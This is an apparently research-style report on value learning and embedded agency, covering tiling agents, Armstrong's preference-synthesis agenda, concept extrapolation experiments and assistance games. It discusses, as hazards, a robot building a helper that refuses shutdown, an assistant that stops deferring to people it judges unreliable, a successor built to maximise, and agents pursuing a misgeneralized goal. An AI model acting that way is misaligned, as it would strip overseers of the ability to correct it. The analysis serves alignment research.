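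In *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, Wang (2025) studies a related conflict, in which rewrites that raise an agent's utility can damage its ability to learn. An agent can therefore keep its utility function and still become worse at learning how to satisfy it. Wang derives a limit on the capacity of the agent's models, roughly how complicated they can become, and self-modification is safe within that limit. Numerical experiments compare agents that only pursue utility with "two-gate" agents, which preserve their ability to learn.

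### Trusting a successor you can't predict

The realistic agent predicts how its next policy will act. Emmy can't do this for a successor more intelligent than she is, because if she could predict its every move, she could choose moves as well as it does. She has to trust it to use its intelligence for her goals without knowing exactly what it will do. Demski and Garrabrant call this Vingean reflection, and compare it to planning a driving route to a new city without planning every step you will take there. Ordinary decision theory leaves out this problem because it assumes that an agent knows everything that follows from its beliefs, including all its future choices.

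Researchers study this trust as the problem of tiling agents. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes an agent that creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which then do the same, like a repeating pattern of tiles. *Seeking Collaborators*, a research project description, gives a more exact definition, in which a set of properties tiles if no self-modification will change them when the original agent and its successor both have them.

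Suppose Emmy acts only when she has proved that an action is safe, and wants a successor that follows the same rule with the same proof system. She can't check its proofs in advance, so she has to reason that whatever it proves safe is safe. Her proof system would have to prove, for every action, that if it can prove the action safe, then the action is safe. By Löb's theorem, which led the agent in the five-and-ten problem to take the $5, the system could then prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones. This difficulty is called the Löbian obstacle. Emmy could trust a successor with a weaker proof system, but then each successor's system would have to be weaker than the one before.

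She could instead trust her successors without proof. Demski and Garrabrant say that such agents tend to avoid contradictions but can't be relied on. An agent like this may put off a task forever, as in the procrastination paradox.

The positive results that Demski and Garrabrant cite lie between these two failures and apply only to limited agents such as satisficers, which aim for a good enough result instead of the best one. For other agents, having a utility function doesn't remove the obstacle. Emmy could know exactly what she wants and that her successor wants the same thing, but still be unable to establish that her successor's reasoning is sound.

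### Tiling results since 2025

Some researchers are still working on the version with proofs. *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) considers a program that accepts provably safe successors but fails to prove that it is safe itself, and shows how a small change lets the program trust itself again. Other researchers prefer probabilities. In the discussion of *Seeking Collaborators*, one said they had lost interest in the Löbian approach because probabilistic results seemed strong enough and needed "much less suspicious-looking solutions".

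*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* reports a theorem of this kind by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport. It concerns an updateless agent, which chooses its policy before it observes anything. For every observation *o*,

$$\mathbb{E}[u \mid \pi(o) = a_m] \;\le\; \max_a\, \mathbb{E}[u \mid \pi(o) = a]$$

where *a*ₘ is any action that modifies the agent and *a* ranges over the actions that don't. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself.

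The proof treats a self-modification as fixing in advance what the agent will do in some other situation. It assumes that fixing an action in advance is worth exactly as much as taking the same action without the modification. It also assumes that the agent trusts itself to pick the best action in the other situation, so it gains nothing by fixing that action in advance. Alice, for example, wouldn't need to edit her program if she were updateless, because she would already keep her cards hidden.

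The theorem requires coherent beliefs and logical omniscience, neither of which Emmy has. *Tiling Without Omniscience* tries to replace omniscience with gradual learning. If the agent's trust in its own future choice is wrong by at most *ε*, its preference for a self-modification is at most *ε*. As the agent learns, these errors approach zero on average. The result also needs assumptions about how the agent's choices in different situations are related, and the proposed way of avoiding them requires the agent to explore.

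An agent's average number of mistakes per round can approach zero even if it never stops making them. For example, an agent that made a mistake only on rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would make 11 mistakes in the first 1,024 rounds. Such rare mistakes might be acceptable in weather forecasts, but one bad rewrite could destroy the learning agent itself.

Demski has more recently studied trust without trying to perfect decision theory first. MATS's *Abram Demski*, his mentor page for the research programme, describes a model with two logical inductors, one representing the progress of human science and philosophy and the other the progress of AI. He asks when one should trust the other. A logical inductor has beliefs but needn't have a utility function, so part of the problem of trusting a successor can be studied without deciding what form the successor's goal takes.

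### How much of the stability depends on the utility function

A realistic agent keeps its goal because it predicts what a rewrite would lead to and judges the result by what it values now. It can do both without a utility function on complete worlds. With Jeffrey-Bolker preferences, Emmy could treat "I rewrite my goal" as an event and compare its desirability with that of leaving her goal alone. The theorem about updateless agents already involves comparing averages of this kind, although they are averages of an ordinary utility function.

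An agent with incomplete preferences could also keep part of its goal stable. Thornley's agent prefers the Fabergé egg to the egg minus a dollar, and would refuse a rewrite that reversed this preference and cost it the dollar. But it might accept a rewrite that made it prefer the wedding album to the egg, since it doesn't rank either above the other. A value-learning system built this way could start with an accurate record of what someone hasn't decided and end up with a firm preference she never had.

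Other formats, such as the quantilizer, do worse. A quantilizer picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of a range of actions that its designers trust on average. If its scores for those actions are wrong by 0.02 on average and it picks from the top 10 per cent, it overestimates its choice by at most 0.02/0.1 = 0.2 on average. This limits the damage from a badly specified goal. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep this method when it improves itself or builds a successor. One of its top-scoring actions might be to build an agent that maximises the score.

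A fixed rule such as "take the larger bill" gives the agent no way to evaluate rewrites. Adding "never change your own code" would protect the rule but also forbid harmless changes that make the program faster. A utility function lets the agent judge every rewrite it can predict, including risky ones. The chess agent could accept the rewrite worth 7.25 games because it could weigh a likely gain against an unlikely loss. An infra-Bayesian agent that had no idea how likely the rewrite was to fail would compare a worst case of 0.5 games with the 6 it expects now, and refuse.

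The case for other formats is partly an analogy, because Everitt and colleagues prove their theorem only for agents with a single utility function. Still, a utility function is probably an easier way to achieve stability, but not the only way. For value learning, it also matters when the agent becomes stable, because an agent that starts protecting its goal before it has finished learning what people want will also protect any mistakes in that goal.

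## Checking Armstrong's value-learning agenda part by part

An agent that protects its goal needs to start with a good one, and Armstrong's 2019 agenda is a plan for building one. The finished goal would be a utility function, U_H (H for human), that combines one person's preferences at a particular moment. Most of the work comes before the utility function is built, so we could drop the function and still keep much of the plan.

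Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that people have strong opinions about how to combine the preferences, but that finding the preferences matters more because it determines what there is to combine.

### Preferences inside mental models

The agenda is a kind of inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI works out what people want from evidence such as their behaviour. But Armstrong had earlier co-written a proof that behaviour can't reveal someone's preferences unless we assume something about how rational she is. A commuter who always picks the journey she likes best behaves exactly like one with the opposite tastes who always picks the journey she likes least. Favouring simple explanations doesn't help much, since the explanation with reversed tastes is hardly longer than the sensible one.

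Armstrong therefore looks for preferences in people's mental models. A partial preference is a comparison in someone's mental model between two situations that differ in only one respect. For example, a woman going to the cinema might prefer to have a friend with her. Her model contains herself, the film, and whether the friend is there, and almost everything else in the universe could be different without affecting it. Each partial preference has a weight, which is how strongly the person feels about it.

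Many judgements are more complicated than this. *Simple and composite partial preferences* considers whether saving a valuable relic from a cathedral would be worth a firefighter's life. It answers no, but only after several steps: firefighters accept such risks, they are probably young, and visitors could still enjoy the cathedral without the relic. The agenda collects the simple comparisons behind such judgements.

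Armstrong admits that nothing in nature forces us to treat these comparisons as preferences. One consequence of treating them this way is that two people who always behave alike could have different preferences if they think differently.

This part of the agenda suits an embedded person well. Emmy can't store a model of her whole world, but a partial preference needs only the small model she is using at the time. Her comparisons don't have to agree with one another, but she does have to make them. Armstrong's example of instinct without preference is newly hatched turtles, which walk towards the light because the sea used to be brighter than the land. If some of the commuter's habits work the same way, they contain no preferences for the AI to collect.

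One reader of the agenda thought the real difficulty came earlier, in deciding which part of a physical system has preferences. The reader suspected that once someone had solved that, "preferences" might no longer be a useful step on the way to a utility function. This is the problem of Emmy's unclear boundary, seen from the AI's side. Armstrong answers by pointing to the brain's internal models, which narrows the search but doesn't fully identify the part that has preferences.

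### Linking thoughts to the world

The AI can't use "I'd rather be dry" until it knows which activity in the commuter's brain stands for "dry" and what that activity refers to outside her head. Philosophers call this the symbol grounding problem. Armstrong treats it as a matter of prediction. If researchers think a pattern of neural firing stands for hunger, they can check whether people who show the pattern go on to eat. If the pattern appears only when people are having sex, the researchers have matched it to the wrong concept. They also have to avoid defining the pattern so elaborately that it matches something in the world by accident.

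Each concept also has what Armstrong calls a web of connotations, the things that normally go with it. People who want "natural" products often assume that these are healthy, traditional and non-polluting. In a very different world, it might be hard to say what counts as natural, but the AI could still look for things that are healthy and don't pollute.

Another reader valued positive conscious experiences but couldn't tell which physical systems have them, and didn't see how machine learning could extend such a preference to every possible universe. Armstrong agreed that it couldn't yet. He classed the problem as one of symbol grounding, which is reasonable but doesn't make it easier. A third reader pointed out that the AI's own symbols need grounding too, because U_H has to connect with the AI's model of the world and with the actions it can take. That is a version of the pointers problem,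 and it would remain if the AI's goal had a form other than a utility function.

### Questions nobody asks aloud

At any moment a person has only a few partial preferences in mind. The agenda also counts those she would form if someone asked her a short question, which Armstrong calls a one-step hypothetical. The question can include a prompt like "Imagine that you and your family are in space", but not a long story that might talk her into something. *One-step hypothetical preferences* suggests allowing about a week for the questions and considering each as if it were the first that week, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. Nobody could ask them all, so the AI has to estimate what she would say.

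Short questions also leave the AI less room to influence what it learns, and Armstrong relies on separate methods, such as indifference, to remove its incentive to ask leading questions. The hypotheticals are counterfactuals, which embedded agents have trouble with. The AI is predicting a person's answer rather than its own choice, so it can avoid the five-and-ten problem, but it still has to predict correctly how she would react to questions she will never hear.

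In some situations she may have no reaction to find. Armstrong imagines a people bred to be slaves, who don't enjoy slavery but want very strongly to be slaves. Most objections to slavery rest on the fact that it is forced on people who hate it, and those facts have come apart here. Armstrong says human values are contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined, and that only the last of these is really hard to deal with. He would give less weight to answers about extreme situations, and would have the AI avoid futures in which our moral categories stop working. (He thinks *Star Trek* is fine, since its characters face choices we already understand.)

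Beliefs cause a further problem, which arises even in ordinary cases. Suppose the woman is thinking about going to the cinema tonight. Going with her friend has a desirability of 5 and going alone has a desirability of 1. She gives each a probability of 0.3, and there is a 0.4 chance that she stays at home. The desirability of going is the average of the two cases, weighted by probability. Then she hears that her friend is probably free, and the probabilities change to 0.45 and 0.15:

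$$\frac{0.3 \times 5 + 0.3 \times 1}{0.6} = 3, \qquad \frac{0.45 \times 5 + 0.15 \times 1}{0.6} = 4$$

Going to the cinema now looks better to her, although her values haven't changed. An AI that saw only the rise from 3 to 4 might conclude that she had grown fonder of her friend. The result would also have been 4 if the desirability of going together had risen from 5 to 7 and the probabilities had stayed at 0.3 each.

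We can tell these apart with a one-step question, by asking her to compare going with her friend and going alone. She would report a difference of 4 if only her beliefs had changed, and 6 if she had grown fonder of her friend. Holding everything else fixed removes the effect of her beliefs about her friend's plans, but not the effect of her other beliefs, because the 5 is an average over whether the film is good and whether her friend is in a bad mood.

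The AI has to learn a person's beliefs along with her values, which Armstrong's agenda requires anyway. If someone wants to date a particular man because she thinks it would make her happy and respected, Armstrong wants U_H to count happiness and respect. If she is wrong about the man, an AI acting on U_H would steer her away from him.

### Weighting and adding

The AI next groups similar partial preferences and extends each group to cover every possible situation. It then puts the groups on a common scale, multiplies each by its weight and adds them. Armstrong expects this to resolve most contradictions, since preferences are rarely exact opposites. For example, an altruist with murderous urges could satisfy both preferences by doing charity work and playing violent online games.

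Say the commuter has two relevant preferences, one for exercise and one for comfort, and can cycle, walk to a bus stop or take a taxi:

| Option | Exercise (weight 2) | Comfort (weight 1.5) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Bus | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Taxi | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

The bus scores highest. But suppose the AI knows only that the weight on comfort is between 1 and 2. Cycling still scores 2, while the bus could score anything from 1.8 to 2.6. Cycling is better below a weight of 1.25 and the bus is better above it, so the AI can't rank the two. It can rule out the taxi, which scores at least 0.6 less than the bus at every weight in the range. If the AI picks the bus, it scores at most 0.2 less than it would with the best option.

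Armstrong makes a similar argument about whole moral theories. Total utilitarianism favours the largest sum of wellbeing, and average utilitarianism favours the most wellbeing per person. A powerful AI with a 50/50 mix of the two might create a very different future from one with a 45/55 mix. But Armstrong argues that someone who weights the two theories roughly equally should find neither future disastrous, as long as U_H also includes the rest of what she cares about. The commuter's case supports this when the range of weights is narrow, but if the weight on comfort could be as high as 6, the taxi might be the best choice.

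The choice of common scale also affects the result. Armstrong was using a method that scores the best possible outcome 1 and the average outcome 0. He told the Future of Life Institute that he had found no method with all the formal properties one would want. If the three journeys count equally towards the average, rescaling the table this way has the same effect as raising the weight on comfort by a quarter. With a comfort weight of 1.1, cycling would beat the bus before the rescaling but lose to it afterwards.

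*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects that utility functions neglect the possibility that some human values are incommensurable, meaning they share no common scale. If that is true of the commuter, then the range from 1 to 2 describes her accurately rather than reflecting a gap in the AI's knowledge, and a more precise number would be made up. Armstrong accepts part of this. He told Filan in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) that for most people, the value of the *Mona Lisa* in human lives is undefined. He thinks this does little harm in practice, because few of the answers they might give would lead to a world without art or a world without people.

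Armstrong's own worked example shows what can go wrong when the method fills a gap in preferences. In *Full toy model for preference learning*, a robot sorts blue eggs and red cubes from a conveyor belt. It dislikes a blue egg moving one step to the right, but has no preference between an egg on the belt and an egg on the floor. The method treats these as separate categories, each with an average value of zero. If the belt has four positions and each step to the right lowers the value by 1, the positions have values of 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. An egg at the left end of the belt now has a higher value than one on the floor, a preference the robot never had. Armstrong recognises that these values are odd. In the discussion of the agenda, he also said he wasn't sure that partial preferences had to be complete before the AI combined them.

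### Preferences about preferences

People also have views about what they ought to want, which Armstrong calls meta-preferences. In his scheme, these meta-preferences change the weights of other preferences. If the commuter wishes she were more active, the AI might raise the weight on exercise from 2 to 2.5. Cycling would then score 2.5 and the bus 2.45, so she would cycle. In the toy model, the robot's meta-preference is that only the sorting bins should matter, which removes the odd values for the belt.

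A person can also have meta-preferences about the method itself, such as wanting it to give extra weight to simple preferences. Each meta-preference may refer only to those below it, because otherwise a simple one like "give less weight to simple preferences" would undermine itself. Where she has no view, the method uses a default, so it always produces an answer. The default is to add up preferences about the world, but to combine preferences about her own identity using a smoothed version of the minimum, so that none of these is sacrificed too much.

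Armstrong doesn't let the process run until a person's preferences and meta-preferences fully agree, because the result might be too far from the preferences she started with. He imagines a version of himself who wants to be more compassionate, as do all his successors. They come to value insects, and then rocks, as much as people, and finally remove the people to protect the mountains.

Armstrong worries most about two things the scheme leaves out. People want to keep improving morally, and it is hard to allow for that without letting their values drift at random. They will also tend to reject an account of their values just because it came from a machine. Even if the AI calculated U_H perfectly, the woman U_H describes could still reject it, because she lives in the same world as the result and can react to it. Armstrong suggests involving her in the construction. He also says that if U_H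 seemed safe enough, we might want the AI to nudge her preferences towards it. A reader asked why she shouldn't be free to change U_H instead. That seems better, since nudging her is the kind of influence the rest of the scheme tries to prevent.

### Why the agenda ends in a utility function

Armstrong agrees that human preferences are very far from a utility function. He wants U_H to be one mainly because he thinks utility functions are more stable when an agent can modify itself. Without one, he argues, an agent loses value for no reason, and its preferences drift according to the order in which it meets its options. He expects people to face the same pressure towards a utility function when they gain more control over their own minds, and thinks some investment bankers have already made themselves maximise expected money. Since our preferences are likely to become fixed anyway, he would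 rather choose the fixed version carefully. He adds that utility functions are easier than other goals to move from one agent or situation to another.

The argument from stability is good but not decisive. The theorem about self-modification shows that a realistic agent keeps its utility function, but an agent that values events could protect its goal by the same reasoning. The claim about lost value depends on coherence arguments, but agents with gaps in their preferences can avoid sure losses.

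Armstrong also says that a utility function can capture almost any preferences, even ones that depend on the order of events. That makes it a safe format, but it weakens his case for stability, because a function that captured drifting preferences would keep the agent drifting. He would reply that if we want drift, we should put it in deliberately. He also concedes that some utility functions won't behave as we expect. For example, one that gives 1 for obeying every rule and 0 for breaking any works just like a list of prohibitions.

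In 2019, Armstrong found the alternatives to utility functions ad hoc. He had invented one himself, for an agent whose preferences depend on the order of its choices, and said he would never seriously suggest building it. Thornley and Petersen's work on incomplete preferences came four years later, so his objection is weaker now.

The commenter's corrigibility example is mostly a case against portability. The two conversion steps turn the designer's test *D* into a utility function on world states *w*:

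$$U(w) = g(D(f(w)))$$

where *f* finds the decision process in a description of the world and *g* turns the score into utility. In the standard agent model *f* is easy, because the agent is separate from everything else. An embedded robot might build a helper that refuses to be switched off. If *f* picks out only the original robot, *D* gives it full marks and the robot has no reason not to build the helper. If *f* has to include everything the robot has influenced, it isn't clear where to stop.

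The designer could avoid this by testing the program directly before she runs it. A good test would fail a program that was going to build such a helper. So people's wish that the robot let them correct it is easier to state about a program than about a world. This suggests that a designer should be able to keep some requirements outside U_H, though it doesn't rule out U_H.

U_H takes as input the state of the world and the state of the person, including their histories, so it can cover preferences such as not speaking ill of the dead. The reader who asked about U_H's inputs also doubted that an AI could learn a better model of the world if U_H was fixed from the start. One way to avoid this problem is to define the function in its owner's terms, as Kosoy suggests.

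Another reader argued that U_H exists only in the AI's model of the person. She is a collection of atoms, which have no preferences until someone describes them with a simpler model. The AI therefore has no "actual preferences" to check its answer against, and can only try to model her as she would want to be modelled. Armstrong agreed, and said this was one reason he writes of constructing U_H rather than learning it. On this view, embeddedness can't make the AI miss a true utility function in her head, because there isn't one. But if the AI changes how it models her, U_H may change too, and nobody can say that the new version is closer to the truth.

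### Rough versions, and repairs to other methods

No AI could calculate U_H exactly, since it depends on the answers to millions of questions that nobody will ask. Armstrong argues that even a poor approximation should avoid the worst outcomes. Suppose an AI knows that people dislike pain and considers ending all close relationships because they sometimes cause it. We can see that most people would hate the result, so a very intelligent AI could see it too. Armstrong thinks it is hard to imagine a disaster that would be obvious to us but not to the AI.

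The agenda's weak point is that an AI can know people would hate something without having any reason to avoid it. A reader asked Armstrong how he would get the AI to aim at the ideal synthesis rather than its own faulty version. He answered that one would give it the definition, the grounding and a list of valid approximation methods, and that this needed more research. The commuter's journeys suggest, more modestly, that rough weights can be enough to rule out the taxi, provided the true weights lie within the range the AI considers.

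The agenda may be most useful for repairing other methods. What people say they want is a poor guide when they have a reason to lie, and so is what they choose when they aren't thinking clearly. A designer could list the exceptions she knows about, but the AI couldn't handle any she missed. Armstrong would explain each exception as a difference between what the method measures and what is in the person's mental model. An AI with that explanation could recognise new exceptions.

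Armstrong thinks other safety methods also need a small part of U_H. A low-impact AI, for example, is supposed to avoid changing the world much. It has to count a nuclear war as a big change, but not switching on an orange lamp, although both have physical effects that spread across the universe. Almost everyone agrees about this, so the AI wouldn't need any individual's preferences. Armstrong gave the whole agenda at least a 10 per cent chance of leading to safe AI, and a 95 per cent chance that some of its ideas would be very useful elsewhere.

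### The parts against the five degrees of change

The table below gives this report's own judgement of whether each part of the agenda could still serve its purpose under each of the five degrees of change. In each column, the person's preferences and the AI's goal are both assumed to take the form in the heading.

| Part | New domain | New averaging | Values for events only | Gaps | No ranking | Reason |
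|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial preferences | Stands | Stands | Stands | Stands | Needs rework | Each is a single comparison, but habits may involve no comparison |
| Symbol grounding | Needs rework | Stands | Stands | Stands | Stands | Rules and habits also refer to things; a new domain needs new links |
| One-step hypotheticals | Stands | Stands | Needs rework | Stands | Needs rework | Answers about events mix beliefs with values; without a ranking, the questions must draw out rules |
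| Weighting and adding | Stands | Needs rework | Stands | Needs rework | Falls | A geometric mean would replace the sum; gaps need a range of weights |
| Meta-preferences | Stands | Stands | Stands | Needs rework | Needs rework | They would change ranges of weights, or approve and reject habits |
| U_H | Needs rework | Stands | Needs rework | Falls | Falls | It can take new inputs, but with gaps a set of functions replaces it |
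| Approximation | Stands | Stands | Stands | Stands | Falls | Rough weights can rule out bad options only if something ranks them |
| Patching other methods | Stands | Stands | Stands | Stands | Needs rework | It relies on the mental model, and would need a similar account of habits |

Adding still works for events because a weighted sum of two desirabilities is itself a desirability, as long as both use the same probabilities.

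The earlier tests gave the strongest support to a new domain, which is compatible with every part of the agenda. They gave some support to valuing events, and showed that gaps are possible but not that embeddedness causes them. If people do have gaps, U_H is the only part of the agenda that fails. The AI would then need a rule for cases such as choosing between cycling and the bus, and its goal would lose some of the stability that Armstrong wanted.

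The commenter who feared that dropping utility functions would undermine the agenda was therefore right about its final product but mostly wrong about the other parts. Only the case in the last column, where people never compare anything, would seriously damage the agenda, and that case is hard to believe. But "stands" means only that a part doesn't need a utility function. Symbol grounding, for example, stands in four of the five columns, though nobody knows how to do it for a whole brain.

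### When the concepts come apart

Armstrong's later work concerns what happens to a goal when its concepts stop fitting the world, which he calls model splintering. Concept extrapolation is the attempt to extend those concepts to the changed world. *Concept Extrapolation* (2023), a primer he co-wrote, uses "value extrapolation" when the concept is a value, a goal or a reward. Cases range from recognising a repainted car to a full ontological crisis. One example in Armstrong's slides, *“Generalised” models*, is a Croatian communist and Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s, who had strong preferences about a country that would soon cease to exist.

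Armstrong also wrote a formal version, *Technical model refinement formalism*, in which a model consists of a set of features, a set of environments and a probability distribution. The ideal gas laws, for example, relate pressure, volume and temperature. Someone who switches to a model of bouncing atoms can translate its predictions back and compare them with the old ones. If they match, the new model only adds detail. If there are several kinds of atom, they may not match exactly, which means the old model was slightly wrong. This resembles de Blanc's maps between models. Armstrong told AXRP that he didn't know whether the formalism was useful except as an aid to thought. He could easily construct cases where extrapolation succeeds and others where it fails, so he regards whether it works as mainly an experimental question.

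The experiments began with pictures of faces. Each smiling face had the word "happy" written on it and each unsmiling face had "sad", so an AI rewarded for happy pictures could have learned to use either the expression or the word. When it is later given smiling faces labelled "sad", it is supposed to detect that the expression and the word no longer match and propose both as possible goals.

Armstrong says this work taught him something about which possibilities are worth considering. If the training pictures show one zero above another, or one "1" above another, people see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. A computer could use hundreds, including every curve of every zero. The AI learns which features matter from new, unlabelled pictures. If it sees a zero above a 1, it can tell that the top and bottom digits can differ, while the curves within each digit still appear together.

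In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on an agent that acts. CoinRun is a video game in which a character dodges monsters and lava to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. The researchers then put the coin in random places and tested each agent on 50,000 new levels.

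Their method, ACE, let the agent explore 50 of the changed levels without reward. From what the agent saw there, ACE produced two candidate goals, which turned out to be reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. A "prudent" version pursued the average of the two. In the other, a person looked at a picture typical of each goal and chose the coin, and the agent then trained on the changed levels with that goal.

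| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right at random | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both goals | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.70% |

The standard agent did barely better than random movement. In one level it jumped up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent went back for the coin in the same situation. This is decent evidence that ACE had found the intended goal, but weaker evidence for the paper's claim that ACE solves the problem. The ACE agent trained on the changed levels and the standard agent didn't, which may account for some of the gap. The ACE agent still missed the coin in 28 per cent of levels, and the paper doesn't report how often an agent trained on those levels with the true reward would have missed it. ACE is also proprietary, so other researchers can't easily check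 it.

A simpler fix for this failure is to vary the coin's position during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that when the coin appeared anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training, the agent learned to find it anywhere. But the designer has to know in advance that the coin's position needs to vary, and ACE is meant for cases where nobody thought of that.

The prudent agent is close to an agent with gaps in its preferences. It has two utility functions that matched on everything in training, and it compromises instead of choosing between them. For value learning, Armstrong suggests taking the logarithm of the value each candidate utility function gives and adding the results, so that a very low value from any one candidate sharply lowers the total. This ranks outcomes that are certain the same way as Garrabrant's geometric mean, but it keeps the independence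 axiom because the AI combines the values before it averages over chance.

Filan objected that two candidates might be exact opposites. For example, someone might want a high bank balance, or she might want a high balance until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length and a low one after that. No compromise would satisfy both. Armstrong replied that such a reversal should leave some trace in what she says or does, and that the AI should ignore it if it doesn't. He accepted that the method fails for values that really are opposed, and called the method a placeholder. He also suggested that concept extrapolation could help with symbol grounding. An AI trained on videos of happy people should find "actual people being happy" a fairly simple explanation of its rewards, even though "videos of happy people" fits them best. He said he believed this strongly but hadn't proved it.

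Armstrong told Filan that our values are clearly not pieces of a single, well-defined utility function. His model of what extrapolation can do instead is legal equality, which people built from many conflicting feelings about fairness, with no original version to recover.

In 2025 and 2026 other researchers were still working on the same failure. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) argues that when a system relies on a pattern that held only in training, as the CoinRun agent did, a change of environment can directly cause it to pursue the wrong goal. It concludes that existing methods for handling changed data should help with alignment.

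*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) asks how many imperfect measures of a goal a system must learn from before it does well on measures it hasn't seen. Each measure has its own examples, its own way of scoring errors and its own limit on acceptable error. One could treat the commuter's partial preferences as such measures and ask how many an AI would need before it could predict the rest. The paper's guarantees depend on assumptions about how the observed measures relate to the unobserved ones. Those assumptions would be reasonable for buses and bicycles, but much harder to defend for the people bred to want slavery, about whom the commuter may have no preference to predict.

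## Applying the same check to other value-learning agendas

Other value-learning plans depend on a utility function to very different degrees. Some assume that people have one, and at least two don't aim to learn one.

### A game in which only one player knows the goal

An assistance game has two players, a person and an AI assistant, who act in the same environment and receive the same reward. Only the person knows what earns the reward. The framework is also known as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, write the quantity that both players try to maximise as

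$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R; \theta)\right]$$

Here *s* is the state of the environment at step *t*, the two *a* terms are the actions of the person and the assistant, and *γ* makes later rewards count for less. The goal is *θ*, which only the person can see. The utility function is *R* with *θ* filled in. The assistant starts with a probability for each possible goal and updates these probabilities as it watches her act.

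This gives the assistant a reason to accept correction. Suppose the commuter's phone is choosing whether to book her a taxi. It assigns an 80 per cent chance to the booking being worth 10 to her and a 20 per cent chance to its being worth −20. Booking without asking has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the phone asks first, and she refuses exactly when the taxi would be bad for her, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the phone asks.

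Demski and Garrabrant ask readers to imagine playing this game with a toddler, who doesn't know the rules and often makes bad choices. If the toddler answers correctly only half the time, asking is worth 0.8 × 0.5 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.5 × 20 = 2, which is less than the 4 expected from acting without asking, so the assistant doesn't ask. That may be the right way to treat a two-year-old who refuses medicine, but a very intelligent AI might see every adult much the same way. A toddler may also have no definite goal to discover. He might want both to stay at the park and to be at home, and no value of *θ* would describe him correctly.

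Earlier experiments with assistance games used about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues built a version in the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant helps build a house from a blueprint that only the person can see. Each correct change to a block earns a reward of 1, and each incorrect change earns −1. A standard training method produced assistants that built between 0 and 7 per cent of the house, apparently because most of their early guesses were wrong, so they learned to do very little. Their method, AssistanceZero, trains a neural network to predict the house and the person's next actions, and uses those predictions to plan.

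With a simulated person, the AssistanceZero assistant built 26 per cent of the house and cut the person's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built about 3 per cent. Real players rated the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert. The players were impressed that when they broke one or two misplaced blocks, the AssistanceZero assistant would remove others that were wrong in the same way.

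This is good evidence that an assistant can help someone without being told her goal. But the blueprint is a complete goal, described in blocks that both players recognise, and nothing the assistant does can change it. An AI helping an embedded person can't rely on any of these three conditions.

Two papers from 2026 improve the theory of assistance games. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* studies players who meet repeatedly, and gives efficient learning methods for both. In the long run, the players earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best policies would earn. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists believe is false. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* points out that full planning in these games is still too slow for an assistant to do while running, and looks for strategies it could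 compute in time.

The game can probably work without a single utility function. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case in which each action is paired with an instruction to shut down or not, and the person communicates her preferences over these pairs. Non-Archimedean utilities allow one consideration to outweigh any amount of another, which violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom. The 63 per cent guarantee compares amounts of ordinary reward, so it wouldn't carry over without a new proof. If the person had no ranking at all, the players would have no shared goal, and the game would no longer explain why the assistant should ask questions or learn from corrections, though it could still do both.

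### Finding the user inside the physics

Kosoy's plan, PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), depends even more heavily on people having utility functions. It builds on infra-Bayesian physicalism. The AI uses the bridge transform to find out which programs the universe is running. It then looks for its precursors, meaning agents that could have prevented it from existing by acting differently. It works out which precursors are human and acts on a combination of those humans' utility functions. The AI discards any hypothesis that includes a precursor that is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI, because such a hypothesis probably describes a simulation run by something hostile.

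To find an agent's utility function, the AI compares what the agent does with what random policies would achieve. For a program *G* and a candidate utility function *U*, the score is

$$g(G \mid U) - K(U), \qquad g(G \mid U) = -\log_2 \Pr_{\pi}\left[\,U(\pi) \ge U(G)\,\right]$$

where *π* is a random policy and *K*(*U*) is the length in bits of the shortest program for *U*. A function scores well if it is simple and few random policies would satisfy it as well as *G* does.

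Suppose the commuter makes 200 choices, each between two options. Only one policy in 2⁶⁰ would keep her as dry as her own does, and "stay dry" takes 20 bits to write, so that function scores 60 − 20 = 40. The function "make exactly these 200 choices" fits her better, since only one policy in 2²⁰⁰ satisfies it, but listing the choices takes about 200 bits, so it scores about 0. Subtracting the length of the description is how PreDCA deals with Shah's objection that any behaviour maximises something.

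One reader raised a possible objection. If a program for her brain took only 100 bits, the function "act exactly as this brain would" would score 200 − 100 = 100, which is higher than the score for "stay dry". Real brains take far more bits to describe, but people also make far more than 200 choices. The objection assumes that the random policy is equally likely to be any sequence of actions, so picking policies differently might avoid it.

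The formula for *g* needs only a ranking, because it depends on whether one policy does at least as well as another. It gives no result if the commuter doesn't rank the two. Kosoy expects the utility functions of imperfect agents to be somewhat ambiguous, and suggests resolving the ambiguity arbitrarily or cautiously, but an arbitrary choice would hide any real gaps in the ranking. Combining several people's utility functions also requires a common scale, as in Armstrong's agenda.

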